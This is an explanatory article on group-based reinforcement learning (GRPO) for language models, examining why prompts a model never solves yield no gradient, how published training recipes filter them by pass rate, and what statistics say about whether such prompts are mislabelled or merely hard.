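# Prompts a model never gets right: what reinforcement learning discards when it filters by difficulty

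## How group-based reinforcement learning works, and why a prompt that always fails teaches nothing

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after those models have learned to predict text, mostly to improve skills whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. In the most common version, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If every answer fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the question, and developers often drop it to save computing time. Whether dropping these questions does any harm depends on what they are, which cannot be inferred from the method's arithmetic.

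A prompt is the text the model receives. A rollout is one complete answer, including any reasoning before the final line. Models pick each token (a word or a fragment of one) partly at random, so two rollouts on the same prompt usually differ. A maths prompt comes with a reference answer, and a programming prompt comes with a set of tests. The verifier, a program or sometimes another model, checks the rollout against the answer or tests and assigns a reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, though some tasks use graded scores. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the rollout is correct. The rollouts for one prompt at one training step form a group, often of 8 or 16, and the pass rate is the share of them that receive the reward.

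The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a lighter variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, credit the proposal to their teammate Junxiao Song. By April 2026 *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) could describe it as the de facto standard for training billion-parameter models on checkable tasks. PPO needs a second neural network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the critic and takes its expectation from the group. Each rollout i gets a number called its advantage:

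Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. For each token in the rollout, the algorithm computes the change to the model's parameters that would make that token more likely in its context, then applies the change in proportion to the advantage, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a sensible step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than about 20 percent per batch.

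The original recipe also includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy, normally the model before this stage of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the standard implementation of GRPO puts this penalty in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. Because the penalty is not part of the reward, it cannot create reward differences between the rollouts in a group.

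### One group of eight

Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for a prompt and one of them is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38. The update pushes the model strongly towards the one success and weakly away from each of the seven failures. The values for other groups of eight are as follows:

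| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

These figures use the population standard deviation, as does *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) divides by the slightly larger sample standard deviation, which would change +2.65 and −0.38 to +2.47 and −0.35, but nothing below depends on this choice.

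If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Programmers avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator or by setting the advantages to zero. Either way, the reward contributes nothing to the parameter update, even though each rollout may be thousands of tokens long. A prompt with this result is a zero-success prompt for that model and that number of samples.

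Penalizing wrong answers more heavily does not help when every answer is wrong. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. Eight wrong answers then have a mean of −1, so subtracting the mean leaves zero for each. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, does in its recipe, doesn't help either, because subtracting the mean still gives zero. GRPO counts a failed rollout as bad only when another rollout in its group did better. A wrong solution gets −0.38 in a group of eight with one success, but the same solution gets zero if all eight fail.

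In the bottom row of the table, all eight rollouts are correct, so each reward equals the group's mean. A prompt that the model always solves therefore changes the model no more than one it never solves. A group whose rewards are all equal is a zero-variance group, and a group with mixed rewards is a gradient-carrying group. The gradient is the direction and size of the change to the parameters.

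Zero-variance groups are common. Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 37,970 maths prompts eight times each before any training, and it got either zero or eight answers right on 51.4 percent of the prompts. The split between all-wrong and all-right groups depends on the model. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reported 61 percent all-wrong groups and 5 percent all-right ones for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged over the first 200 training steps. For larger models, a greater share of the zero-variance groups were all-right.

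A developer can make the advantage negative instead of zero. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) subtracts 0.5 from every advantage in an all-wrong group, so the update lowers the probability of the answers the model just produced. But eight wrong answers contain little information about what a right one would be. The probability shifts to other answers the model was already likely to write, and on a problem it cannot solve, those are mostly wrong too.

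### Leaving in, replacing, deleting

Difficulty filtering means choosing training prompts by their pass rate. Developers do it offline, before training starts, or online, at each step. Researchers use "filtering" for practices with quite different consequences, but in all of them, a prompt with no successes at a given step contributes no reward gradient at that step.

The least intrusive practice is to leave zero-variance groups in the batch. They add nothing to the sum of the gradients but still count in the average. In the run with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, each step generated 2,048 rollouts, of which about 692 belonged to gradient-carrying groups. Dividing by 2,048 instead of 692 makes the reward gradient about a third as large. A developer can correct this by dropping the zero-variance groups after generation and averaging over the rest. As *RAGEN-2* (2026) sets out formally, such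 a filter only masks gradients, and the new average rescales the update without changing which rollouts contribute to it. The rescaling can still affect results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tried both versions on an 8-billion-parameter model learning maths, and the run that dropped zero-variance groups from the average levelled off at a higher pass rate.

A further step is to replace the group, which Yu and colleagues named dynamic sampling. Their method has become the standard reference for online filtering. At each training step, the system draws a batch of prompts, generates a group of rollouts for each, discards every group that is all right or all wrong, and adds the rest to a buffer. It repeats this until the buffer is full, then updates the model. Their batch held 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so if half of all prompts gave zero-variance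 groups, filling it would take about 16,400 rollouts instead of 8,200.

Their stated reason for filtering is that more prompts reached an accuracy of 1 as training went on, so fewer groups in each batch carried a gradient and the update became noisier. The rule also excludes prompts with an accuracy of 0, because their groups carry no gradient either, but they don't separately discuss what these failing prompts might be. When they added dynamic sampling, the last of several changes, the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. That gain reflects the combined effect of keeping the batch full and removing both kinds of group, so it is little evidence about the effect of removing the all-wrong groups alone.

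How much extra computation dynamic sampling takes depends on how it is measured. Yu and colleagues found that total training time stayed about the same, because a few very long rollouts dominate generation time and the model needed fewer steps. Koyluoglu counted rollouts and found that dynamic sampling needed 2.1 times as many as his own method, which predicts before generation which prompts will give mixed results. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) proves that, in a setting where the model may decline to answer, resampling does not alter the expected reward-driven change per rollout. The same learning happens in fewer steps, but each step takes more computation.

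Dynamic sampling discards the group but keeps the prompt in the pool, so the system may draw it again later, when the model has changed. Some versions also retry the prompt immediately. *Failure makes the agent stronger* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), for example, optionally draws extra rollouts for a prompt whose group showed too little variation, then applies the filter again.

Offline deletion removes any chance of learning from a prompt later in training. Before training, a model answers every prompt several times, and the developer removes those with a pass rate outside the chosen band. This uses the least compute of the three practices, because the training run generates no rollouts for the removed prompts. It is also the only one that permanently excludes prompts based on the starting model's results. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from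 other problems can enable it to occasionally solve a prompt it always failed before. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible for a group of that size. Koyluoglu found that selecting prompts once before training recovered between half and two thirds of the gain from updating the selection as the model learned, though his comparison covers prompts that are too easy as well as those that are too hard.

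Some developers treat the easiest and hardest prompts differently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* permanently removes a prompt once its pass rate reaches 0.9, based on the observation that a prompt that has become easy usually stays easy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called SRPO, which removes all-correct prompts after each pass through the data but keeps the all-wrong ones, because the updated model may solve some of them next time.

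### What the drift penalty still does

A zero-variance group has no reward gradient, but if the loss contains a KL penalty, the group still pulls the model back towards the reference copy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this effect in isolation. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The researchers sampled 512 rollouts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and picked out 190 problems on which the rollouts were either all right or all wrong. They then ran GRPO on those 190 alone. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated what was left of the update. The researchers concluded that such problems hold the model in place and do not add to its abilities.

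This is close to a check of the arithmetic, because a penalty for drift has little to correct when nothing is pushing the model away from where it started. It also mixes the two kinds of problem, so it cannot show the effect of all-wrong problems alone. The same researchers also trained the model on one problem at a time, and on three of their ten hard problems the reward was zero at both the start and the end. After those three runs, the model scored 63.6, 64.0 and 62.8 percent on a standard 500-problem maths test, compared with 64.0 percent before this training.

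The pull can matter a good deal in an ordinary run, where other groups move the model. *Target Policy Optimization* trained a small network on a toy task that rewarded only a fully correct string of eight binary symbols. At the start, every attempt failed in about 90 percent of groups. Masking the zero-variance groups, including their penalty, raised GRPO's final error from 6.3 to 29.7 percent, averaged over 30 runs. This happened because the algorithm made four passes over each batch. After the informative groups had shifted the shared parameters, the failed groups steadied the model by pulling it back towards its state when the batch was sampled.

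Evidence from real language models suggests the opposite. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained on problems that the starting model solved at most once in sixteen attempts. The KL penalty, combined with a bonus for varied output, destabilised training. Exempting zero-variance groups from both terms reduced the instability, but removing both terms worked better. This is consistent with the reward gradient coming from a few groups while the other terms act on all of them. *DAPO* and *Olmo 3* both drop the KL penalty, and in recipes like theirs an all-wrong group left in the batch has no effect except that it is counted in the average.

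### What a zero-success prompt might be

The algorithm treats eight zeros the same way whatever caused them. We don't yet know what these prompts are, or how removing them affects the skills and values a model learns. There are four main possible explanations for these failures.

The prompt may be mislabelled, meaning that its reference answer, tests or verifier reject correct answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* gives the example of a word problem that asks for the cost of fourteen days of pills but has the cost of one day as its reference answer. The prompt may be contested, so that informed people disagree about which answer is better and the reference answer records one side. It may touch a misconception, where the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time and so hardly ever samples the right one. Or it may be merely hard, with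 a sound reference answer that the model could reach given more attempts, some help or further training.

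## What published training recipes discard

Developers who publish a training recipe usually report how many prompts they started with, what rule they used to filter them, and how many they kept. They give two reasons for dropping prompts that a model never solves. These prompts provide no gradient, so generating rollouts for them wastes compute, and a problem that a capable model always fails may have a wrong reference answer. Filtering by pass rate removes the prompt in either case, so developers don't have to find out which reason applies.

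### From 699,000 problems to 38,000

*Magistral* (2025), the report on the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes one such filter in detail. The developers started with 699,000 maths problems and worked through five steps:

1. They removed proofs and problems with several parts, which a rule-based verifier cannot check reliably, and rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones. This left 501,000 problems.
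2. An existing model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times. The developers removed the problems it never solved and those it solved at a high rate.
3. They trained a model with 24 billion parameters on the remainder by reinforcement learning, purely to use it as a grader.
4. This stronger model attempted the entire original dataset, again 16 times per problem, and the developers removed the easiest problems and those still unsolved.
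5. They removed problems on which most of the 16 samples gave the same final answer and that answer contradicted the reference. This left 38,000 problems.

The developers call the second grading crucial because they think filtering with Mistral Large 2 alone would have discarded many difficult but valid problems as unsolvable. They publish only the three totals, so it is unclear how many problems the stronger grader saved. It is also unclear how many of the 463,000 problems removed after format filtering were too easy, how many were unsolved, and how many were removed by the consensus rule in step 5.

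The consensus rule is based on the idea that when a model keeps reaching one answer and the reference gives another, the reference is more likely to be wrong. The never-solved problems have already been removed, so the rule mostly catches problems with a few successes. Suppose ten of 16 samples answer 12, two answer 15, and the reference answer is 15. This group produces a gradient, and GRPO would make the two answers of 15 more likely. Deleting the problem avoids teaching the model an error if the true answer is 12, but removes a prompt that could have corrected a systematic error if it is 15.

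For programming problems, Mistral's developers repaired suspect tests instead. They ran the solutions they had collected for each problem on its tests. When the solutions largely agreed on an output but none passed the test, the developers assumed the test was wrong and replaced its expected output with the most common one.

### The choice of grader

Developers often measure difficulty with a model other than the one they will train. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA prepared data for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but measured difficulty with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. They kept a maths problem only if R1's majority answer among up to eight attempts was correct. People who inspected the problems that R1 consistently failed often found ambiguous wording or errors from optical character recognition, the software that turns scanned pages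 into text, so the team discarded those problems. They also excluded programming problems that R1 failed in all eight attempts.

They filtered the maths problems to improve data quality. R1's failures do not determine the advantages of a 7-billion-parameter model, but they are stronger evidence of a possible defect than the small model's own failures would be. Still, "often" does not give a rate, and they inspected only the failures, so there is no comparison with the problems R1 solved.

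Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, describe a similar rule at Microsoft as a way to remove incorrect reference answers. For problems from an online maths forum, at least two of 16 answers from Qwen3-32B had to match the reference. They also accepted only whole-number answers, because common verifiers fail to match equivalent expressions such as (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) and (a+c)(c+b)(b+a). With such a verifier, a problem the model solves every time can appear to have a success rate of zero. Later in training, they removed only the problems solved eight times out of eight, which cut the set from 42,000 to 17,300, and kept any unsolved ones.

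*MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports excluding problems where all five rollouts were right or all five were wrong, because such groups have zero advantage and waste compute. The developers kept fairly easy problems, with pass rates around 0.8, because these seemed to stop the model from drifting away from reasoning that already worked.

That argument is weaker for Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained *Open-Reasoner-Zero* with PPO, because PPO's critic can give a failed answer a nonzero advantage even when the whole group fails. They still removed problems with a pass rate of zero. After 1,100 training steps, however, they found about 13,000 prompts that their largest model solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts, and trained only on those for the last 100 steps. The cut-off allows prompts the model never solved, so at this stage they treated persistent failure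 as a weakness in the model that more training might fix.

| Recipe | Grader and attempts | Problems removed by pass rate or agreement | Problems kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Mistral Large 2, then a 24B model; 16 each | Never solved, too easy, or majority contradicts reference | 38,000 of 699,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, maths | DeepSeek-R1; up to 8 | Majority answer wrong | about 49,000 |
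| Chen and colleagues, code | DeepSeek-R1; 8 | All attempts failed | 8,520 |
| Shang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B; 16 | Fewer than two matches (forum problems only) | 42,000 of over 100,000 |
| Li and colleagues | A 32B model distilled from R1; 5 | All right or all wrong | 62,000 of about 1 million |
| Hu and colleagues | A language model | Pass rate zero or too high | about 129,000 |

The last column also reflects other filters, such as those for format and duplicates, so differences between rows are weak evidence of how strict each difficulty rule was.

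Filtering by a weak model's results can discard problems that a stronger model could solve. Mistral's second pass was meant to prevent this. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) filtered one of its programming datasets using the pass records that came with it, and removed every problem that CodeLlama-Instruct, an older programming model, had failed on every attempt. A newer model might have solved many of those problems.

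### Recipes from late 2025 and 2026

More recent recipes still filter by pass rate, but several treat prompts the model always solves differently from prompts it never solves. NVIDIA has published more than one rule. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it removed prompts that the starting model always solved, then moved from easier to harder prompts during training. When progress stalled, it measured the pass rates again with the best model so far and built a new sequence. The paper doesn't mention removing unsolved prompts. For *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which trains a larger Nemotron model to write olympiad proofs, NVIDIA kept only the 9,597 problems that the model solved in one to three of four attempts. Another language model judged the proofs, so a problem could also score zero because the judge rejected valid ones. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists "reward profiling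 before training" among its changes from an earlier model.

Some developers now keep unsolved tasks on purpose. *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples evenly across pass rates from 0 to 80 percent and pairs each of its 5,000 tasks with a successful example solution. Before grading difficulty, its developers used a language model to remove ambiguous or conflicting scoring criteria, which deals with some of the suspect items without using the pass rate. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, skips all-wrong groups during training but keeps those tasks in its released dataset. Its developers wanted to avoid discarding valid tasks that may just be too hard, and to save the cost of checking them with a much stronger model. They had not validated the tasks when generating them, and their 9-billion-parameter model found solutions for roughly 60 percent of the prompts it sampled.

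Other developers reconsider failed prompts later in training. *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes prompts with a pass rate above 0.8 but keeps those the model never gets right in the pool, where they may qualify at a later step. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) selects prompts within a band of pass rates before training, then filters the unused part of the dataset again with intermediate versions of the model.

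Developers also still suspect that some questions a model never answers correctly are defective. In *LongZero* (2026), a model writes its own questions about long collections of documents, and the developers keep only those it answers correctly on some attempts but not others. They found that the questions it always failed were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same attribute. Defects may be more common in machine-written questions than in published competition problems, so this finding may not apply to other datasets. *P1-VL* (2026), a recipe for physics olympiad problems, describes items with a pass rate of zero as "either hard-core reasoning steps or malformed questions".

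The same kind of filter has spread to tasks without a single correct answer. *QUBRIC* (2026) uses a judge model to assign rewards according to a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and aims for prompts in a band of 20 to 50 percent. Without the filter, the score on the difficult part of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, fell by 6.8 points. But the unfiltered set included overly easy and low-signal prompts as well as overly hard ones, so this result doesn't show that the hard ones caused the loss. A prompt may also score persistently low because its rubric reflects a preference that other informed people reject.

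These reports are good evidence of what developers do and why, but they cover only developers who describe their data preparation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues complained that the original DeepSeek-R1 report had omitted its data curation and specific training recipe, and Li and colleagues wrote that the training data and methods of commercial systems remained largely unclear. Even with open recipes, the nature of the dropped items is mostly unknown. A remark that failed problems were often defective comes from informal inspection, and measuring how often they are defective takes a systematic audit.

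### How often every rollout fails

The share of all-wrong groups depends heavily on the size of the model. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* reports it for four Qwen3 base models on one set of maths problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. The researchers measured the starting models on 5,000 prompts, then recorded the groups that three of the models produced during the first 200 training steps:

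| Parameters | All wrong before training | All wrong during training | All right during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 61% | 5% |
| 1.7 billion | 63% | 47% | 9% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 38% | – | – |

A filter on zero-variance groups therefore removes mostly unsolved prompts from the smallest model's batches, but a substantial share of the prompts it removes from the 4-billion-parameter model's batches have become too easy. Longer training also increases the share removed for being too easy. By the end of their second stage, Shang and colleagues were rejecting over 70 percent of the problems in a batch because every rollout was correct.

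At all three sizes, the all-wrong share during training was 13 to 19 points below its starting level. The model must soon have solved, at least once, many of the prompts it failed eight times at the start, and an offline filter based on the starting model would have deleted them. Some of this gain may come from formatting. The verifier looked for a boxed answer near the end of the rollout and compared it with the reference as a string, so a base model could reason correctly and still score zero until it learned the required format.

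Dynamic sampling needs more prompts when the model fails often. If a share p of prompts gives all-wrong groups, collecting the same number of other groups takes 1/(1 − p) times as many prompts. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found p above 35 percent when training models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which means over 1.5 times as many prompts. At 61 percent, it would take about 2.6 times as many.

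They also reported a correlation of −0.86 between the share of zero-success prompts and test performance, and suspected that these prompts hold a model back. They calculated it from a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from just two variants of GRPO, one stronger than the other. A better model solves more training problems and more test problems, so the correlation would appear even if zero-success prompts did no harm. They also divided each variant's score by the higher of the two at that checkpoint, so the leading variant always scored exactly 1 and the correlation largely reflects the gap between two runs. Testing whether unsolved prompts hold a model back would require runs that differ only in how they treat those prompts.

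### Skipping a prompt before the model tries it

Some researchers predict each prompt's pass rate and skip unpromising prompts, which avoids generating groups that dynamic sampling would discard. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor based on BERT, a small language model, to estimate pass rates from the question text. The predictor learns from the rewards of the ongoing run and from the main model's perplexity on each question (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text), so its estimates can change as the main model improves. It only learns for the first 100 steps. After that, the system keeps prompts with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, which filtered out about 41 percent of the candidates.

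On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 37.9 with plain GRPO to 39.4, with almost the same computing time (530 GPU-hours against 528). DAPO reached 39.8 but took 905 GPU-hours. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the training data.

The drawback of this saving is that the band excludes many prompts the model would have learned from. A prompt that the model solves 15 percent of the time falls below the cut-off, yet a group of eight attempts at it would contain at least one success about 73 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can discard informative prompts when the predictor is wrong, and when they made the filter more aggressive, accuracy peaked and then fell.

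*DARE* (2026) compared several ways of predicting a prompt's difficulty. It found that predictions from text embeddings (numerical representations of the prompts) and from a running statistical estimate of each prompt's pass rate were more accurate than a language model's judgment. Past results can go out of date, however. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) uses past results to select prompts, then filters them a second time. Most of the prompts that the second filter rejected were relatively easy, so the past results had overstated their difficulty.

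The pass rate a filter targets also matters. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter on Qwen3-0.6B that favoured prompts with a predicted pass rate near one half. In the setting where this filter helped most, the researchers lowered the target to one quarter, still avoiding prompts with a prediction near zero, and the gain over plain GRPO disappeared. For a small model on a fixed set of problems, the benefit came from favouring easier prompts, which gives developers a reason to skip hard ones even when those would provide a gradient.

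A wrong prediction can also be hard to correct. Zhao and colleagues update their predictor with data from the prompts that the main model attempts, so the estimate for a skipped prompt changes only through what the predictor learns from other prompts. Skipping a prompt also leaves no failed answers to inspect, and inspecting them is the most direct way to tell a mislabelled item from a hard one.

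## What a score of zero says about a prompt

Most of these filters drop a prompt after five to 16 failed rollouts. If the model's true pass rate on a prompt is p (the share it would get right over unlimited attempts) and the rollouts are independent, all n rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a true pass rate of 5 percent on a prompt therefore has a 66 percent chance of failing eight times in a row.

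The problem is familiar in medicine, where a small trial may end without a single case of some side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing no events: 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for a 95 percent bound. The same formula gives an upper bound on the pass rate after n failures:

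| Rollouts, all failed | Chance of this result if p is 5% | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 31% |
| 16 | 44% | 17% |
| 32 | 19% | 8.9% |
| 64 | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 256 | 0.0002% | 1.2% |

The bound of 31 percent means that a prompt with a higher pass rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of failing all eight attempts. Even so, among 10,000 prompts with a pass rate of 31 percent, about 500 would fail all eight. More failed attempts lower the bound but never bring it to zero. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) applies the formula to a question with no success in 8,192 samples, which gives a bound of 0.037 percent.

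Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, warn against treating every prompt with zero successes in eight attempts as unsolved. If a model has a 99 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, its pass rate on that problem is about 1.8 percent, and it will fail all of its first eight attempts 87 percent of the time. A filter based on eight attempts will therefore usually drop a problem that the model can solve.

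The true pass rate also depends on how the developer runs the model. Chen and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per answer in training and 4,096 in testing. A problem whose shortest solution takes 3,500 tokens would have a pass rate of zero under the training limit, no matter how good the model was and even if the reference answer was correct.

### A worked example

The bound applies to each prompt separately. Estimating how many unsolved prompts are mislabelled also requires knowing how common label errors and very hard problems are in the dataset. Bayes' rule combines these rates with the failure probabilities. The numbers in this example are invented.

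Suppose that 10 percent of prompts have a wrong reference answer that the model never produces. The other 90 percent are sound. Of these, 60 percent have a pass rate of 50 percent, 30 percent have a pass rate of 10 percent, and 10 percent have a pass rate of 1 percent. In a dataset of 1,000 prompts, the expected numbers are as follows:

| Type of prompt | In the dataset | No success in 8 | No success in 64 |
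|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, never passes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sound, p = 50% | 540 | 2 | 0 |
| Sound, p = 10% | 270 | 116 | under 1 |
| Sound, p = 1% | 90 | 83 | 47 |
| All | 1,000 | 301 | 148 |
| Share mislabelled | 10% | 33% | 68% |

A developer who deletes every prompt with no success in eight attempts removes 201 sound prompts along with the 100 bad ones. More than half of those sound prompts have a pass rate of 10 percent, and eight more attempts at each of these would produce at least one success for 57 percent of them.

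Further sampling raises the mislabelled share because sound prompts keep leaving the zero-success set while mislabelled ones stay. It doesn't find more label errors, since all 100 were already in the set after eight rollouts. Using a stronger model also raises the share. If it raised the three pass rates to 90, 50 and 10 percent, about 40 sound prompts would fail all eight rollouts, and 72 percent of the unsolved prompts would be mislabelled. This is why DeepSeek-R1's failures were better evidence of defective problems than a 7-billion-parameter model's would have been.

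The prediction about further sampling agrees with an audit of programming tasks in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Of the tasks that stayed unsolved after 16 more attempts, 79 percent had flawed tests, compared with 34 percent of the tasks the model solved in those attempts.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The answer depends heavily on how common label errors are in the dataset. If only 2 percent of the prompts were mislabelled, they would make up about 8 percent of the prompts still unsolved after eight rollouts and 28 percent after 64. A prompt that scores zero on every rollout is therefore less likely to be mislabelled if it comes from a carefully checked dataset than if it was scraped from a forum.

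How quickly sampling clears out the sound prompts also depends on how many of them have tiny pass rates. The example has none below 1 percent, so they clear quickly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can take much longer when many pass rates are near zero. The chance that any single problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the unsolved share of a whole dataset can fall much more slowly, as a power law. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this share falls in proportion to n^(−b), where n is the number of attempts, exactly when the density of pass rates p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). A smaller b means that more problems have pass rates near zero and that the unsolved share falls more slowly. Pass rates of the Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 128 competition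 problems had a heavy tail of this kind.

Koyluoglu provides a more realistic distribution than the invented 60/30/10 split. He fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to pass rates measured with Qwen3-4B. The fitted curve is U-shaped, with most prompts close to 0 or 1 and few in the middle. It predicts shares of zero-variance groups 3 to 5 points above those he measured in training with a smaller model. Near zero the curve has a b of 0.32, so doubling the number of attempts removes only about a fifth of the remaining unsolved prompts. Using this curve for the 900 sound prompts changes the mislabelled share considerably:

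| Rollouts, all failed | Share mislabelled, 60/30/10 split | Share mislabelled, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33% | 31% |
| 64 | 68% | 47% |
| 256 | 94% | 58% |

The two versions almost agree after eight rollouts and then diverge. The fitted curve probably overstates the number of hard but sound problems, because Koyluoglu's measurements include any mislabelled prompts in his data, and fitting a smooth curve means counting those as problems with very low pass rates. Eight rollouts per prompt are too few to tell whether a group of prompts has pass rates of exactly zero or just above zero.

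The estimate for an individual prompt also depends on the starting assumption, or prior. To decide how much weight a problem should get in training, Chen and colleagues start from a uniform prior, under which every pass rate is equally likely. Zero successes in eight attempts then give an average estimate of 10 percent, compared with 3.7 percent when Koyluoglu's curve is the prior. Neither prior gives any weight to a pass rate of exactly zero, so no number of failures could show that a prompt is unsolvable. Someone who suspects label errors needs a prior that gives zero some weight, as in the worked example.

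The example also assumes that the model never produces the wrong reference answer. If it did so in 2 percent of rollouts, twice the pass rate of the hardest sound prompts, the mislabelled share of the zero-success set would rise from 30 percent after eight rollouts to 37 percent after 64, then fall below 8 percent after 256. Mislabelled prompts would leave the set when the model gave the wrong reference answer and was rewarded for it.

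### Labels that a model can and cannot produce

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this difference to classify wrong labels. A wrong label is inactive if the model has no chance of producing a rollout that matches it, and active if the model has some chance. The same label can therefore be inactive for one model and active for another.

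A wrong reference answer can mislead a model under GRPO only if at least one rollout matches it. Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 40 but the reference answer is 41. If seven rollouts in a group of eight answer 40 and one answers 38, none matches the reference, so the group contributes no gradient and the correct answers are not penalised. But if one of the eight answers 41 instead, it receives an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others receives −0.38, so the update makes 41 more likely and 40 less likely.

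The same reasoning holds for graded rewards. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) applies it to speech recognition, where one model learns from transcripts that another model wrote. If a transcript contains a wrong word and every rollout has the right one, all the rollouts lose the same amount of reward for that word, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the penalty. Ordinary supervised training pushes the model towards the wrong word even if the model would never have written it. With GRPO, this push grows with the chance that a rollout reproduces the error. The paper calls this "self-limiting rather than self-correcting", since a rollout that does contain the error is still reinforced.

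In practice, the distinction between active and inactive labels is a matter of degree. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so nearly every wrong label is literally active. Yang and colleagues use a looser definition in their experiments, creating inactive labels from strings the model is unlikely to output. A label's effect depends on how often rollouts match it. If each rollout has a 1 percent chance of matching the wrong label, about 8 percent of groups of eight rollouts contain a match. If the chance is 10 percent, about 57 percent do. Each match also makes the next one more likely, so a nearly inactive label can become active during training.

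Programming tasks seldom have a single reference answer that could be wrong, but the same distinction applies to their tests. As Zhang and colleagues explain, tests that reject every reasonable solution give all rollouts a reward of 0 and only waste computation. Tests that reject some correct solutions and accept others produce a gradient that favours solutions that happen to match a detail missing from the task description. Tests can also accept wrong solutions, which training then reinforces.

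Deleting zero-success prompts therefore does less to protect a model from bad labels than it may seem to. It removes inactive labels, which under GRPO use computing time but teach the model nothing. Active labels mostly produce groups with mixed rewards, so they pass the filter. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses a particularly misleading kind, replacing correct reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Experiments that plant wrong labels differ on how much noise is tolerable, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds no safe level. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, active labels lowered maths scores more than inactive ones at every noise level.

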